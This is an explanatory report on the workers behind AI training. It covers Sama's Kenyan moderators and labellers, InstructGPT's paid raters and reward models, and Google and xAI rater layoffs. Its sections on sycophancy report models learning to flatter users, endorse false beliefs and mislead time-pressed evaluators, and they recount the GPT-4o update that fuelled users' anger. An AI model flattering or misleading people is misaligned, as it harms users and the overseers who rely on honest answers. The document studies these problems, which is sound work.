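OpenAI wanted a classifier to filter toxic text out of ChatGPT's answers and its training data. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, found that about three dozen Sama workers labelled text for it, in separate teams for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. They read passages of between 100 and more than 1,000 words, some describing child abuse and torture in detail. Most earned a basic salary of 21,000 shillings ($170) a month, plus about $70 because the material was explicit.

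Sama disputes much of what the workers in both jobs said.

| | Workers' accounts and documents | Sama's or the client's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Moderators' time per item | About 50 seconds on average | Meta says it asks contractors to let reviewers take the time they need |
| Moderators' hours | Up to 45 a week in a 2019 contract | Sama says it caps them at 37 |
| Labellers' quota per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 passages | Sama says 70; OpenAI says it set no targets |
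| Labellers' take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2.00 | Sama says $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Labellers' counselling | Rare and unhelpful | Sama says individual and group sessions were always available |

The quota affects the quality of the labels as well as the strain on the workers. Someone who reads 240 words a minute for nine hours without stopping gets through about 130,000 words. At that pace, they could finish 250 passages only if the passages averaged about 500 words or less, and they would have no time left to think about the labels. With 70 passages, they would have more than seven minutes for each.

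### Evidence of psychological harm

The best-known figure comes from former moderators' lawsuit against Meta and Sama. In December 2024 the Guardian reported that medical assessments had found severe post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) in more than 140 Facebook moderators in Kenya. *Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites that report and adds a survey in which 134 current and former African moderators answered standard questionnaires on distress and wellbeing. Of these, 55% had moderate-to-severe or severe distress. The share was 78% among those who had worked on Meta's platforms and 47% among TikTok's moderators. African moderators also reported more distress and lower wellbeing than moderators in Europe and Asia had in comparable surveys.

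Neither group is a random sample. The people with diagnoses were seeking compensation, and the survey recruited through moderators' online groups, where people with grievances may be more likely to gather. Gebrekidan is also a co-author of the survey. These figures do not show that 55% of African moderators are severely distressed.

But healthy moderators staying out of the case would raise only the percentage diagnosed with severe PTSD, not the number. If the diagnoses are right, at least 140 people who did this work had severe PTSD. Sama had at most a few hundred moderators at any one time. Even if 500 people had done the job over four years (a figure assumed for illustration), 140 would be 28% of them, which is very high for any occupation.

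It is harder to say how much of the illness the posts caused. The doctors saw the moderators after the job had ended and had no record of their health before it. Some were refugees who might already have had traumatic experiences, and all had lost their jobs. The workplace could also be harmful. *The Unknown Women of Content Moderation* (Ranta, 2024) reports sexual, mental and physical abuse of women who worked as moderators at Sama.

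The survey's comparison of platforms is similarly uncertain. All 49 Meta moderators in the survey had left the job, while 44 of the 78 TikTok moderators were still in it, and former moderators were more distressed than current ones. The gap between Meta and TikTok may therefore partly reflect whether people had work. Former moderators might be more distressed because the harm lasts, because the worst affected leave, or because unemployment is bad for people.

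Research elsewhere supports a link between moderators' distress and the material they view. Abdelkadir and colleagues summarise a 2024 study by Spence and others of moderators in the Americas, Asia and mainly Europe. Those who saw graphic content daily had more distress and lower wellbeing, a pattern that is harder to explain by unemployment or by who joins a lawsuit. Moderators also had higher levels of clinical depression than police who work with child abuse material. Good support may help, though the evidence is thin. At one Asian contractor, 61% of the moderators surveyed said the wellness service made them feel valued or heard.

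Sama could have provided a much better test. Gebrekidan estimates that about 1,500 data workers had desks in its main building, close to the moderators. Many labelled ordinary images for the same employer, under similar pressure. Testing both groups when they joined and again a year later would have separated the effect of the posts moderators reviewed from the effect of the job.

### How conditions could affect decisions

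There is some evidence from Sama that exhausted, badly paid moderators make worse decisions, but nobody has published error rates that would settle the question.

Time per item is the best-documented issue. Facebook's guidelines told moderators to watch only the first 15 seconds of a video before approving it, if the title, transcript, top comments and thumbnail looked innocent and nobody had flagged a particular moment. Perrigo found a two-hour video in Amharic whose speaker called for ethnic cleansing in coded language, well after the first 15 seconds, which make up 0.2% of its length. An Ethiopian group, Network Against Hate Speech, told TIME in March 2021 that it had reported the video and more than 70 others, and Facebook took at least three more months to remove this one. The rule could easily explain the failure, but nobody outside Facebook knows whether a moderator ever opened the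 video. Meta says the rule saves time on long videos that seem harmless, which is a reasonable defence if moderators spend the saved time on worse ones.

Pressure for accuracy may also make the job more harmful. Moderators could blur a video or watch it in black and white, but one told Perrigo that they avoided both because an unclear picture led to mistakes, which lowered their score.

There are figures for how many moderators left, but none for the effect of their departures. Six Ethiopian moderators resigned in one week in January 2022, during a civil war, when Facebook needed them most. If all six worked in one language, and that language had about 20 moderators, the figure Gebrekidan gives, it lost nearly a third of its team. Training took three weeks, and learning the slang and politics of a war presumably takes longer. Comparing the accuracy of new and experienced moderators would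 show how much the departures reduced accuracy. Sama must have had the data, since it scored everyone weekly.

Knowledge of language and context is even harder to measure from outside. Meta argues that local offices supply reviewers who know the language and culture, and an office in Nairobi is better placed for this than one in Dublin. But the 11 languages covered leave out most of those spoken in the region. Knowing the context also has a drawback. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes a moderator who saw friends' faces in the queue within weeks of starting.

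*Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) describes a lawsuit over dangerous Facebook posts that stayed up. The posts identified Meareg Amare, an Ethiopian chemistry professor, as Tigrayan and linked him to a rebel group. Commenters called for quick action. Gunmen killed Amare in November 2021, three weeks after the first post. The petitioners blame Facebook's algorithms for spreading such posts, so a victory for them would not show that moderators in Nairobi had made a mistake.

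Only testimony supports the idea that fear stopped workers from reporting bad rules, and most of it concerns pay and targets. Sama dismissed Motaung, who had led colleagues in threatening to strike in 2019, for alleged bullying and for putting its relationship with Facebook at risk. Sama denies that there was a strike. Jason White, a quality analyst, emailed a Facebook employee about pay and says he then faced a disciplinary hearing for unauthorised contact with the client. Facebook said its employee had followed protocol.

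Sama's data labellers gave similar evidence to Fairwork, a project based at the University of Oxford that rates companies on working conditions. Fairwork held 46 interviews for its first assessment, *Fairwork AI Ratings 2023* (Cant, Ustek Spilda et al., 2023), and heard of a "culture of fear" in which complaints could cost people their jobs. One team leader called workers who questioned targets "poison". People who are afraid to say that a target is too high may also hesitate to say that a rule is wrong, but neither Fairwork nor TIME documented a bad rule surviving for this reason.

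### What the client can see

Outsourcing puts at least one company between the people who see the posts and the people who write the rules. At Sama, moderators reported to team leaders, who reported to managers, and the managers dealt with Facebook. Most of the information passed up this chain was numerical, such as average handling times and quality scores.

The quality score measures agreement with an analyst who applies the same rules. It can understate a moderator's accuracy, because two people who rightly remove a post for different reasons count as disagreeing. It can also overstate accuracy when the rules are out of date. For example, people may begin using a new phrase to call for violence that the rules do not mention. If the analyst sticks to the written rules, a moderator who leaves those posts up will match the analyst every time. A moderator who recognises the phrase and removes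 30 such posts out of 580 will score about five points lower and could lose the quarterly bonus.

Moderators had some direct contact with the client, Facebook, whose employees came from Dublin every few months to train them, explain new policies and answer questions. Five moderators said Sama managers told them not to mention their pay at these meetings, but apparently they could ask about the rules. The visits were far too infrequent to keep up with a war, and between them, moderators' contracts forbade contacting Facebook staff without permission.

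Questions that reach the client can also go unanswered. In March 2022 a labeller asked OpenAI's researchers whether a story that began with a rape but became ambiguous about consent should be marked as sexual violence. The document containing the question has no answer, and OpenAI declined to comment. Without an answer, labellers have to guess, and the classifier learns from inconsistent guesses.

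Information about working conditions got lost in the same way. OpenAI said it had understood that Sama offered one-to-one counselling, limited exposure to explicit material and let workers opt out without penalty. Even Sama's senior managers told Fairwork that they had not known how many labellers were on one-month contracts, so a client on another continent was unlikely to find out from a weekly score. Meta says it requires contractors to provide industry-leading pay and support and that it pays for independent audits, but it hasn't published the Nairobi audits.

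The African Content Moderators Union and the Swiss non-profit Personaldata.io have mapped data work flowing out of 39 African countries, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The work passes through subcontractors based mostly in the United Arab Emirates, North America and Europe before it reaches clients such as Meta, OpenAI and Samsung.

### Are these good jobs by local standards?

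Sama's workers would probably earn less elsewhere, which is a serious answer to its critics. Three MIT researchers found in 2021 that average pay at Sama, including benefits, was about 2.5 times the Kenyan minimum wage. Janah argued in 2018 that paying much more would distort the local labour market. Sama's minimum pay in 2025 was 30,805 shillings ($238) a month, compared with the 25,000 that Techweez (2025) reported at CCI Global, another outsourcing firm. One labeller who complained to Fairwork about short contracts still rated Sama among the best employers for learning and development.

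The pay looks less generous against other benchmarks. OpenAI's most junior labellers took home $1.32 to $1.44 an hour, when the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52, though the labellers' figures are after tax. Sama told TIME that a pay audit had found moderators earning double the living wage, but Cant and colleagues found that Sama paid many labellers less than the living wage it recommended itself. Sama then promised to raise their pay. A follow-up by Fairwork (2025) found that Sama's living wage calculation left out food for workers' dependants, usually a family's largest expense.

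Even so, most of the workers had chosen these jobs over the alternatives and wanted to keep them, and critics should take that seriously. The argument is weakest for people who moved country for the job before being told what it involved. It also has little bearing on handling times, breaks or counselling, which Sama and its clients could have improved without closing the office. Doubling Sama's $3.9 million contract with Facebook would have added less than 0.1% to the $5 billion that Facebook says it spent on safety in 2021.

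Outside pressure changed some things. In 2023 Fairwork first gave Sama zero out of ten, then raised the score to five after Sama promised 24 changes, such as paying for overtime and offering one-year contracts. The follow-up score was three. Fairwork could not confirm seven of the promised changes. Sama refused to let Fairwork into its offices, so Fairwork relied on 32 interviews with workers recruited through unions, researchers and social media. A missing point means only that Fairwork lacked evidence, so some of the fall may be due to the lost access. Sama has since made or promised 22 more changes. These assessments cover data labelling, as Sama had left moderation by then.

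### When the contracts ended

Sama stopped its work for OpenAI in early 2022, eight months ahead of schedule. It said that OpenAI had asked for images in illegal categories during a separate pilot project. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it never wanted images of child abuse. Employees said their managers told them the reason was an article TIME had just published about Sama's Facebook work. Most of the labellers moved to projects without the $70 bonus, and some lost their jobs. One worker recalled that managers said they wanted to protect staff from such material, and that the staff replied that the work was how they provided for their families.

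In January 2023 Sama announced that it was leaving moderation. It called this a strategic decision, but Gebrekidan writes that managers told staff Meta had ended the contract. TIME put the losses at about 200 jobs and Gebrekidan at 260. Meta moved the work to another contractor, Majorel, which the moderators allege refused to hire anyone who had worked at Sama. If that is true, Facebook lost nearly four years of experience in judging African posts for a reason unrelated to the moderators' performance. Foreign moderators also depended on their employer for the right to stay in Kenya. When Sama dismissed Motaung in 2019, Motaung lost the work permit and had three weeks to leave the country.

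Labellers face the same insecurity. Fairwork found that Sama gives nobody a permanent contract, even after several years, and pays no severance when a fixed-term contract lapses. Workers between contracts wait unpaid on "the bench" to be rehired. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (April 2026) reported that Sama had issued redundancy notices after failing to keep a Meta project. The 1,108 jobs were about a third of the Kenyan workforce that Fairwork had recorded. Africanews (2026) linked the layoffs to the 2019 moderation contract, but Sama had given up that work three years before the layoffs, so the project was probably data labelling.

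Platform workers without an employer can lose their work even faster. Outsource Accelerator, a trade publication, reports that Remotasks, Scale AI's platform for small online data tasks, abruptly left Kenya after workers began to complain in public. Remotasks locked workers out of their accounts, though it said it had paid for all work that met its guidelines.

### Courts, unions and an international standard

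Motaung sued Sama and Meta in May 2022. *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* (Otieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) reports that another 43 moderators sued in March 2023, arguing that Meta was responsible for their conditions because it benefited from their work and controlled parts of it. The number of claimants grew to nearly 200. They say Sama dismissed them unfairly, partly for trying to form a union. The main legal question is whether a company can owe duties to people it never formally employed. Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that Meta could at least be sued there.

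Muthoni reported in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that, by August 2026, 30 former moderators had sued Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion shillings, about $28 million. The Ethiopian hate speech case was due back in the High Court on 12 November. Ngugi (2026) reported in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* that The Oversight Lab, a human rights group, demanded compensation, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing in 2026.

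Kenya's government wants the industry to grow, and President William Ruto has promised a million jobs in digital services. Parliament has considered a bill that could limit outsourcing firms' liability for labour and human rights violations. Nderi (2025) reported in *Kenya* that tech workers had challenged the bill in the High Court, calling it a product of lobbying after the case against Meta and Sama. If the bill's critics are right about its effect, it would weaken the moderators' main route to compensation. Gathimba argues that the government has in effect taken Meta's side.

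Workers have organised independently of their employers. More than 150 moderators founded the African Content Moderators Union in 2023, and labellers have their own Data Labelers Association. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators* lists their demands, which include fair pay, clear contracts and psychological support. Sama adopted a policy on freedom of association after Fairwork's first visit, but by late 2025 it had not recognised any independent workers' body or begun collective bargaining.

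The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency that sets labour standards, has been drafting a standard on platform work. It asked governments to consult employers and unions and send comments by 14 November 2025, ahead of negotiations in 2026. Human Rights Watch, quoted in Mwakilishi, called the negotiations the first major global effort to address platforms' control over pay, assignments and ratings. Such a standard would suit Remotasks' workers, whom the platform could lock out overnight. It may do less for Sama's staff, who already have employment contracts. Their problem is that those contracts are not with the company that has the most control over their work.

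## How paid raters shaped InstructGPT

Besides the Sama workers who labelled toxic text to train a filter, OpenAI had a separate group of about 40 contractors who taught its models what a good answer looks like. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the contractors' judgements were used to train InstructGPT. OpenAI reused the training method for ChatGPT later that year. Companies have changed the method considerably since, but the paper is still the clearest published account of how raters, the data labellers who judge or rank a model's answers, influence a chatbot.

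OpenAI started from GPT-3, a language model that it had trained to predict the next word of text from the internet. Such a model continues a text and doesn't necessarily follow instructions in it. When the researchers asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced three more requests for stories, while InstructGPT wrote about the frog.

### Writing, ranking and scoring

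In the first step, contractors wrote example answers to prompts. Of the 12,725 prompts in the training set, 11,295 came from the contractors, because customers rarely sent GPT-3 clear instructions. The researchers created some of these by recombining the contractors' examples, so the contractors wrote fewer than that number. Half of the answers to the contractors' prompts were 18 tokens (words or pieces of words) or shorter. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to imitate the answers.

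In the second step, contractors ranked the models' answers to 33,207 prompts, four-fifths of them from customers. For each prompt, a contractor put between four and nine answers in order from best to worst. Ranking is an efficient way to collect opinions, because four ranked answers give six pairs to learn from and nine give 36. The whole set therefore held between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, less any ties. OpenAI used these pairs to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer people would prefer.

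The third step needed no raters. InstructGPT wrote about 256,000 answers to 31,144 more customer prompts, or roughly eight per prompt. The reward model scored the answers, and training made high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI also lowered the score when the model moved too far from the version that imitated people, because a model trained only for high scores can learn to write answers that score well but aren't good.

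A contractor's ranking of a few answers could affect how InstructGPT replied to questions that nobody had rated. This makes the method cheap, but it also spreads the raters' mistakes.

### The raters and how often they agreed

OpenAI hired the contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, the company behind Remotasks. Candidates had to flag sensitive text and rank answers much as the researchers did, and the rough pass mark was 75% agreement on each task. They also wrote replies to delicate requests, and OpenAI wanted an average score of six out of seven. Finally, OpenAI asked which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge offensive speech about, because the law did not let it choose contractors by demographic group. The final selection was partly subjective.

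These contractors seem to have had better conditions than the labellers in Nairobi. They could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room, and the paper thanks them by name. Of the 19 who answered an anonymous survey, 17 agreed that the pay was fair and nobody disagreed. However, fewer than half of the team answered, and satisfied contractors may have been more likely to respond.

Pairs of these raters preferred the same answer about 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A second group, which had not been screened, agreed with one another 77% of the time. In an earlier OpenAI project on summaries, even the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time.

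If all disagreement came from random slips, a 73% agreement rate would mean that each rater strayed from a common view about 16% of the time (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73). Differences in taste could produce the same figure. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons, so nobody could tell from the training data which explanation was right. The distinction matters because a developer should average out slips, but averaging two tastes may produce answers that suit neither group.

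### The result against GPT-3

Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt to help it follow instructions. The extra training on human judgements took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

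This result is partly circular because the raters who judged the finished model had also supplied its training data. A second group of raters who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often, so the model had not just learned the first group's particular preferences. But OpenAI had found the second group through the same two companies, and comparing the groups could not reveal preferences they shared.

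Narrower tests also favoured InstructGPT. In tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. The exception was the 1.3-billion-parameter model, which raters had preferred to the much larger GPT-3 but which was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 of its own size.

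### Turning preferences into scores

The reward model gives each answer a single number, its score *r*. The probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is the logistic function of the difference between the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 3 gives the higher-scoring answer a chance of about 95%. Conversely, if a share *p* of raters prefer A, the gap that fits is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Adding ten points to every score would not change the probabilities, because only the gaps matter.

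During training, the reward model's error on each pair is −ln of the probability it gave to the rater's choice, so the error is close to zero when that probability is near 1 and large when it is near 0. OpenAI's reward model correctly predicted the preferences of the raters who had trained it 72% of the time, and those of raters whose choices were not used in training 70% of the time.

### Random slips

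If 80% of careful raters would prefer response A to response B, a reward model trained on enough of their labels learns to score A higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. If the raters are tired and reverse one label in five at random, A is marked as better when a rater prefers A and labels correctly (0.8 × 0.8 = 64%) or prefers B and reverses the label (0.2 × 0.2 = 4%). A's share of the labels falls to 68%, and the gap between the scores falls to ln(0.68/0.32), or 0.75.

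The gap has shrunk by nearly half, but A is still ahead. With enough labels, 68% can be reliably distinguished from a tie, though it takes nearly four times as many of these noisy labels as careful ones to be equally sure that A is better. Extra labels do not bring the gap back to 1.39, but a developer who knew that the slip rate was 20% could, since (0.68 − 0.2)/(1 − 2 × 0.2) = 0.8.

Raters' slips do more damage if they affect some judgements more than others. A rater can see at a glance that an answer sounds confident but has to check whether it is right. Suppose careful raters value correctness at 1.39 points and a confident tone at 1 point, so that a hesitant correct answer beats a confident wrong one by 0.39. If slips reduce the learned value of correctness to 0.75 and leave the value of tone unchanged, the confident wrong answer wins by 0.25. Even random slips can therefore favour confident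 answers over correct ones if correctness is harder to check.

### Shared bias

Collecting more labels does not correct a bias that most raters share. Suppose 60% of them prefer a flattering wrong answer to a plain correct one. The reward model learns to score the wrong answer 0.41 higher, and ten times as many labels would only make that estimate more precise. Measuring how often raters agree wouldn't expose the bias either, because raters who all preferred the flattering answer would agree perfectly.

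Training can then magnify the bias. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this process. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for the three-step method, and sycophancy here means endorsing a user's false belief. In the idealised version, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β*r*), where β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. With a gap of 0.41, each unit of β multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by 1.5. The table starts from an invented model that flatters 10% of the time.

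| Strength of training (β) | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 14% |
| 4 | 36% |
| 8 | 74% |

Even if only 60% of raters prefer the flattering answer, training can therefore produce a model that flatters most of the time. The penalty OpenAI chose for InstructGPT corresponds to a β of 50, though real training only approximates the formula. If 60% of raters preferred the correct answer instead, training would make flattery rarer.

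Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreeing with a user who is wrong. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 replies to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with public reward models. Agreeing scored higher on average on about 30–40% of the prompts. When they then picked the highest-scoring of several replies, flattery became more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. So these reward models favour the truth on most prompts, but stronger training increases flattery on the others.

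### Long answers and confident ones

Length is the best-known example. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites research showing that the answers raters choose tend to be longer, and that training greatly amplifies a slight skew in the data.

Raters have other leanings too. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from the data behind several popular reward models. When only one of the two answers used a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used a lot of jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. The researchers then rewrote answers so that each pair differed mainly in one feature, such as length, jargon or vagueness. Human judges leaned slightly against these features overall (a correlation of −0.12), while the reward models' scores clearly favoured them (+0.36). The human figure is rough, because it comes from only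 100 pairs per feature, each judged by three people. But the difference suggests that some of the bias arises in the reward model, which picks up a superficial feature that happened to go with good answers.

Developers can correct a bias towards long answers once they know about it, though they may overshoot. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on school maths problems. An older model, DeBERTa, chose the correct solution over a wrong one 83.7% of the time when the correct solution was long, but only 49.5% when it was short. Four newer models all did better when the correct solution was short. In one study that *Reward Bias Substitution* cites, simply penalising length more than doubled the failure rate on prompts for which people wanted the longer answer.

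The evidence on confidence is mixed. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters penalise answers that admit uncertainty, so models learn to sound confident. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites several earlier studies in which a confident tone raised people's trust even in wrong answers. InstructGPT, however, hedged too much. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that "there is no way to accurately predict" the outcome and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this happened because they had told raters to reward humility about what can be known. If they were right, raters can share a bias because of their instructions as well as human nature, and a developer can change that bias by rewriting the instructions.

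In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed the general danger of this kind of training. Evaluators working under time limits approved more of a model's answers after the training, although the answers were barely more often correct.

### Do raters reward flattery?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that raters sometimes prefer answers that agree with the user, even when the user is wrong. They analysed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of raters' choices released by the AI company Anthropic, and estimated how much each of 23 features made raters more likely to prefer an answer. Agreeing with the user's views was consistently among the strongest, although no single feature changed the odds much and truthfulness helped too. In a separate test, crowdworkers usually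 preferred a helpful correction of a misconception to a reply that endorsed it, but less reliably when the misconception was hard to spot. The test was demanding because the workers could not look anything up and each flattering reply was the most persuasive of 4,096 attempts.

People also seem to like flattery when they receive it themselves. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than other people did. In experiments with 2,405 participants, those who got flattering replies about a conflict became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. Even so, they rated the flattering replies as better and trusted the model more.

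The newest evidence suggests the raters are less to blame. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) scored the answers in three public datasets of human choices by how far each endorsed what the user had said. HH-RLHF comes from crowdworkers, Chatbot Arena from members of the public comparing chatbots, and Community Alignment from people in five countries.

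| | Chosen answer endorsed the user more | Both the same | Chosen answer endorsed the user less | Wins for the more agreeable answer, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

The 59% in the last column is close to the 60% in the invented example, so the amplification in that example is plausible. But much of this preference is harmless, because it was often strongest where the user was right, and an answer that agrees with a correct user should win. The danger is that the reward model learns to favour agreement in general.

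Raters are only one cause of sycophancy. In the Meta study, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points across 14 models, without any rater involved. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) found that seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged people's behaviour more gently when replying to them than when assessing the same posts independently.

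### When the users became the raters

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release because the model had started to flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

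OpenAI had tried the update on a few users, who liked it. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company relied on the users' response and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. The trial could hardly have caught the model's flattery, because it relied on the same kind of approval that had caused it. OpenAI's release process also had no test for flattery, and the company said it would add one.

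Shapira and colleagues conjecture that flattery gets worse when the person who wrote a prompt also rates the answers, because that person may believe a mistake that the prompt contains. InstructGPT's contractors mostly ranked answers to prompts that customers had written, whereas people who use the thumbs buttons are always rating answers to their own prompts. The GPT-4o episode fits the conjecture but doesn't prove it, because OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past chats.

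### Whose preferences the model learned

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had trained InstructGPT on the preferences of a particular group of contractors, who followed the researchers' instructions and worked with prompts from a particular set of customers, rather than on human values more broadly.

The contractors were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest groups among survey respondents, at 22% each, and Americans made up 17%. About three-quarters were under 35 and none was over 64. More than 96% of the training data was in English. The customers were not representative either, because OpenAI had admitted them from a waiting list that began with its own employees, which tilted the group towards their networks.

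The instructions probably mattered at least as much as the raters' backgrounds. OpenAI's researchers wrote them, revised them during the project and settled borderline cases. While collecting the training data, they told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, they told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". The training priorities may help explain why InstructGPT, when told to be as biased as possible, produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 of the same size. The researchers acknowledged that, in most cases, the model would follow an instruction even if that could cause harm, and called this perhaps its greatest limitation.

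OpenAI's researchers did not claim that they, their contractors or their customers were the right people to ask, and wrote that no system could satisfy everyone's preferences. They also didn't test how different raters or instructions would have changed the model. The Meta comparison, four years later, gives some idea. When a user made an unsound moral claim or misjudged a dispute with someone, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points, while Community Alignment's raters favoured the less agreeable one by two. The two projects also used different questions and compared different models, so the raters may not account for all of the difference. But training on Chatbot Arena's votes would reward a chatbot for siding with such users, while training on Community Alignment's ratings would not.

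## Google's raters, time limits and the move to AI judges

The contractors who trained InstructGPT could ask OpenAI's researchers questions in a shared chat room. Google's raters mostly work for outside firms, further from the engineers, and many say the job became more hurried and harder to do well. Some suspected that they were training the software that would replace them.

### Rating Gemini at GlobalLogic

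GlobalLogic, owned by the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi, supplies people who rate, rewrite and test answers from Google's chatbot, Gemini, and from AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of Google's search results. Google does not say how many people do this work. An organiser who helps the raters told The Nation (2025) that there might be 12,000, spread across seven to ten contractors.

Many of the raters are professionals. In spring 2024 a recruiter offered Rachael Sawyer, a technical writer from Texas, a writing job with a vague title. The job turned out to be rating and moderating Gemini's output, according to Varsha Bansal's investigation for the Guardian, which Antonio Casilli reposted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). Another former worker on Gemini, Dr Harbin, told The Christian Science Monitor that the work was like marking an essay that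 a schoolchild had plagiarised from the internet.

Complaints about speed go back to Bard, Gemini's predecessor. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* summarises a 2023 Bloomberg report in which raters at two other contractors described reviewing answers very quickly for as little as $14 an hour. One GlobalLogic rater told the Guardian that the time limit for each task fell within months from 30 minutes to 15, in which the rater had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words.

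Halving the limit more than halves the time for checking, because reading takes as long as before. Reading a 500-word answer at 240 words a minute takes about two minutes, which leaves 28 of the original 30 minutes and 13 of the new 15. If the answer makes ten factual claims, the time to check each one falls from 2 minutes 48 seconds to 1 minute 18 seconds, which is enough to look up a date but probably not a drug interaction.

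In December 2024 the technology site TechCrunch reported that raters could no longer skip questions that needed expertise they lacked, such as coding or maths. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, GlobalLogic now told them to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they didn't know the subject. They could skip a task only if much of the information was missing or the content was harmful.

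Google replied that raters judge style and format as well as content, according to Kowatek's repost of the Engadget article. It said their ratings do not directly change its algorithms but, taken together, help it measure how well its systems work. This reply is partly fair, because someone with no medical training can tell whether an answer about a drug is clear, and Google can set aside their rating of its accuracy if it reads the attached notes. Google has not said whether it does this. A wrong rating used for measurement does not change the model, but it misleads the people who decide whether the model is ready for the public.

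### The layoffs of 2025

Relations between the raters and GlobalLogic were already bad. Early in 2025, Levario, who led a team of "super-raters", circulated a union survey about pay and conditions. According to Levario's account in Fortune (2025), GlobalLogic then introduced a policy on "social spaces", deleted posts about working conditions and held a meeting to discourage more of them. In April, employees sent the company a letter demanding better pay and job security.

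GlobalLogic and other contractors laid off more than 200 of Google's raters without warning in August 2025, according to Goreja's (2025) summary of WIRED's reporting. Many workers thought this was punishment for speaking up. Others thought AI had replaced them, and internal documents seen by WIRED suggested that GlobalLogic was using raters to train a system to rate answers automatically. Google said that the raters were employees of GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, which were responsible for their working conditions.

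Both suspicions could be right, but the project may also have simply ended. A plan to automate the rating doesn't show that software was doing it by August.

### From generalists to specialists

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, was more open about its reasons. On 12 September 2025 it told at least 500 people on its data annotation team, the company's largest, by email that their jobs were ending (Engadget, *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok*, citing Business Insider). xAI said it no longer needed "most generalist AI tutor positions". Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025) quotes xAI's later announcement, which promised ten times as many specialist tutors in fields such as medicine, finance and science.

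There is a good case for such a change. Anyone could see that GPT-3 had failed to write a story about a frog, but far fewer people can find the mistake in a plausible tax calculation, and a generalist who misses it will reward the model for sounding right. But xAI may not have carried out the second half of its plan. *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure* (Miller, 2026) reported in June that the company had paused hiring specialists to train Grok, though this is a single report from a minor site.

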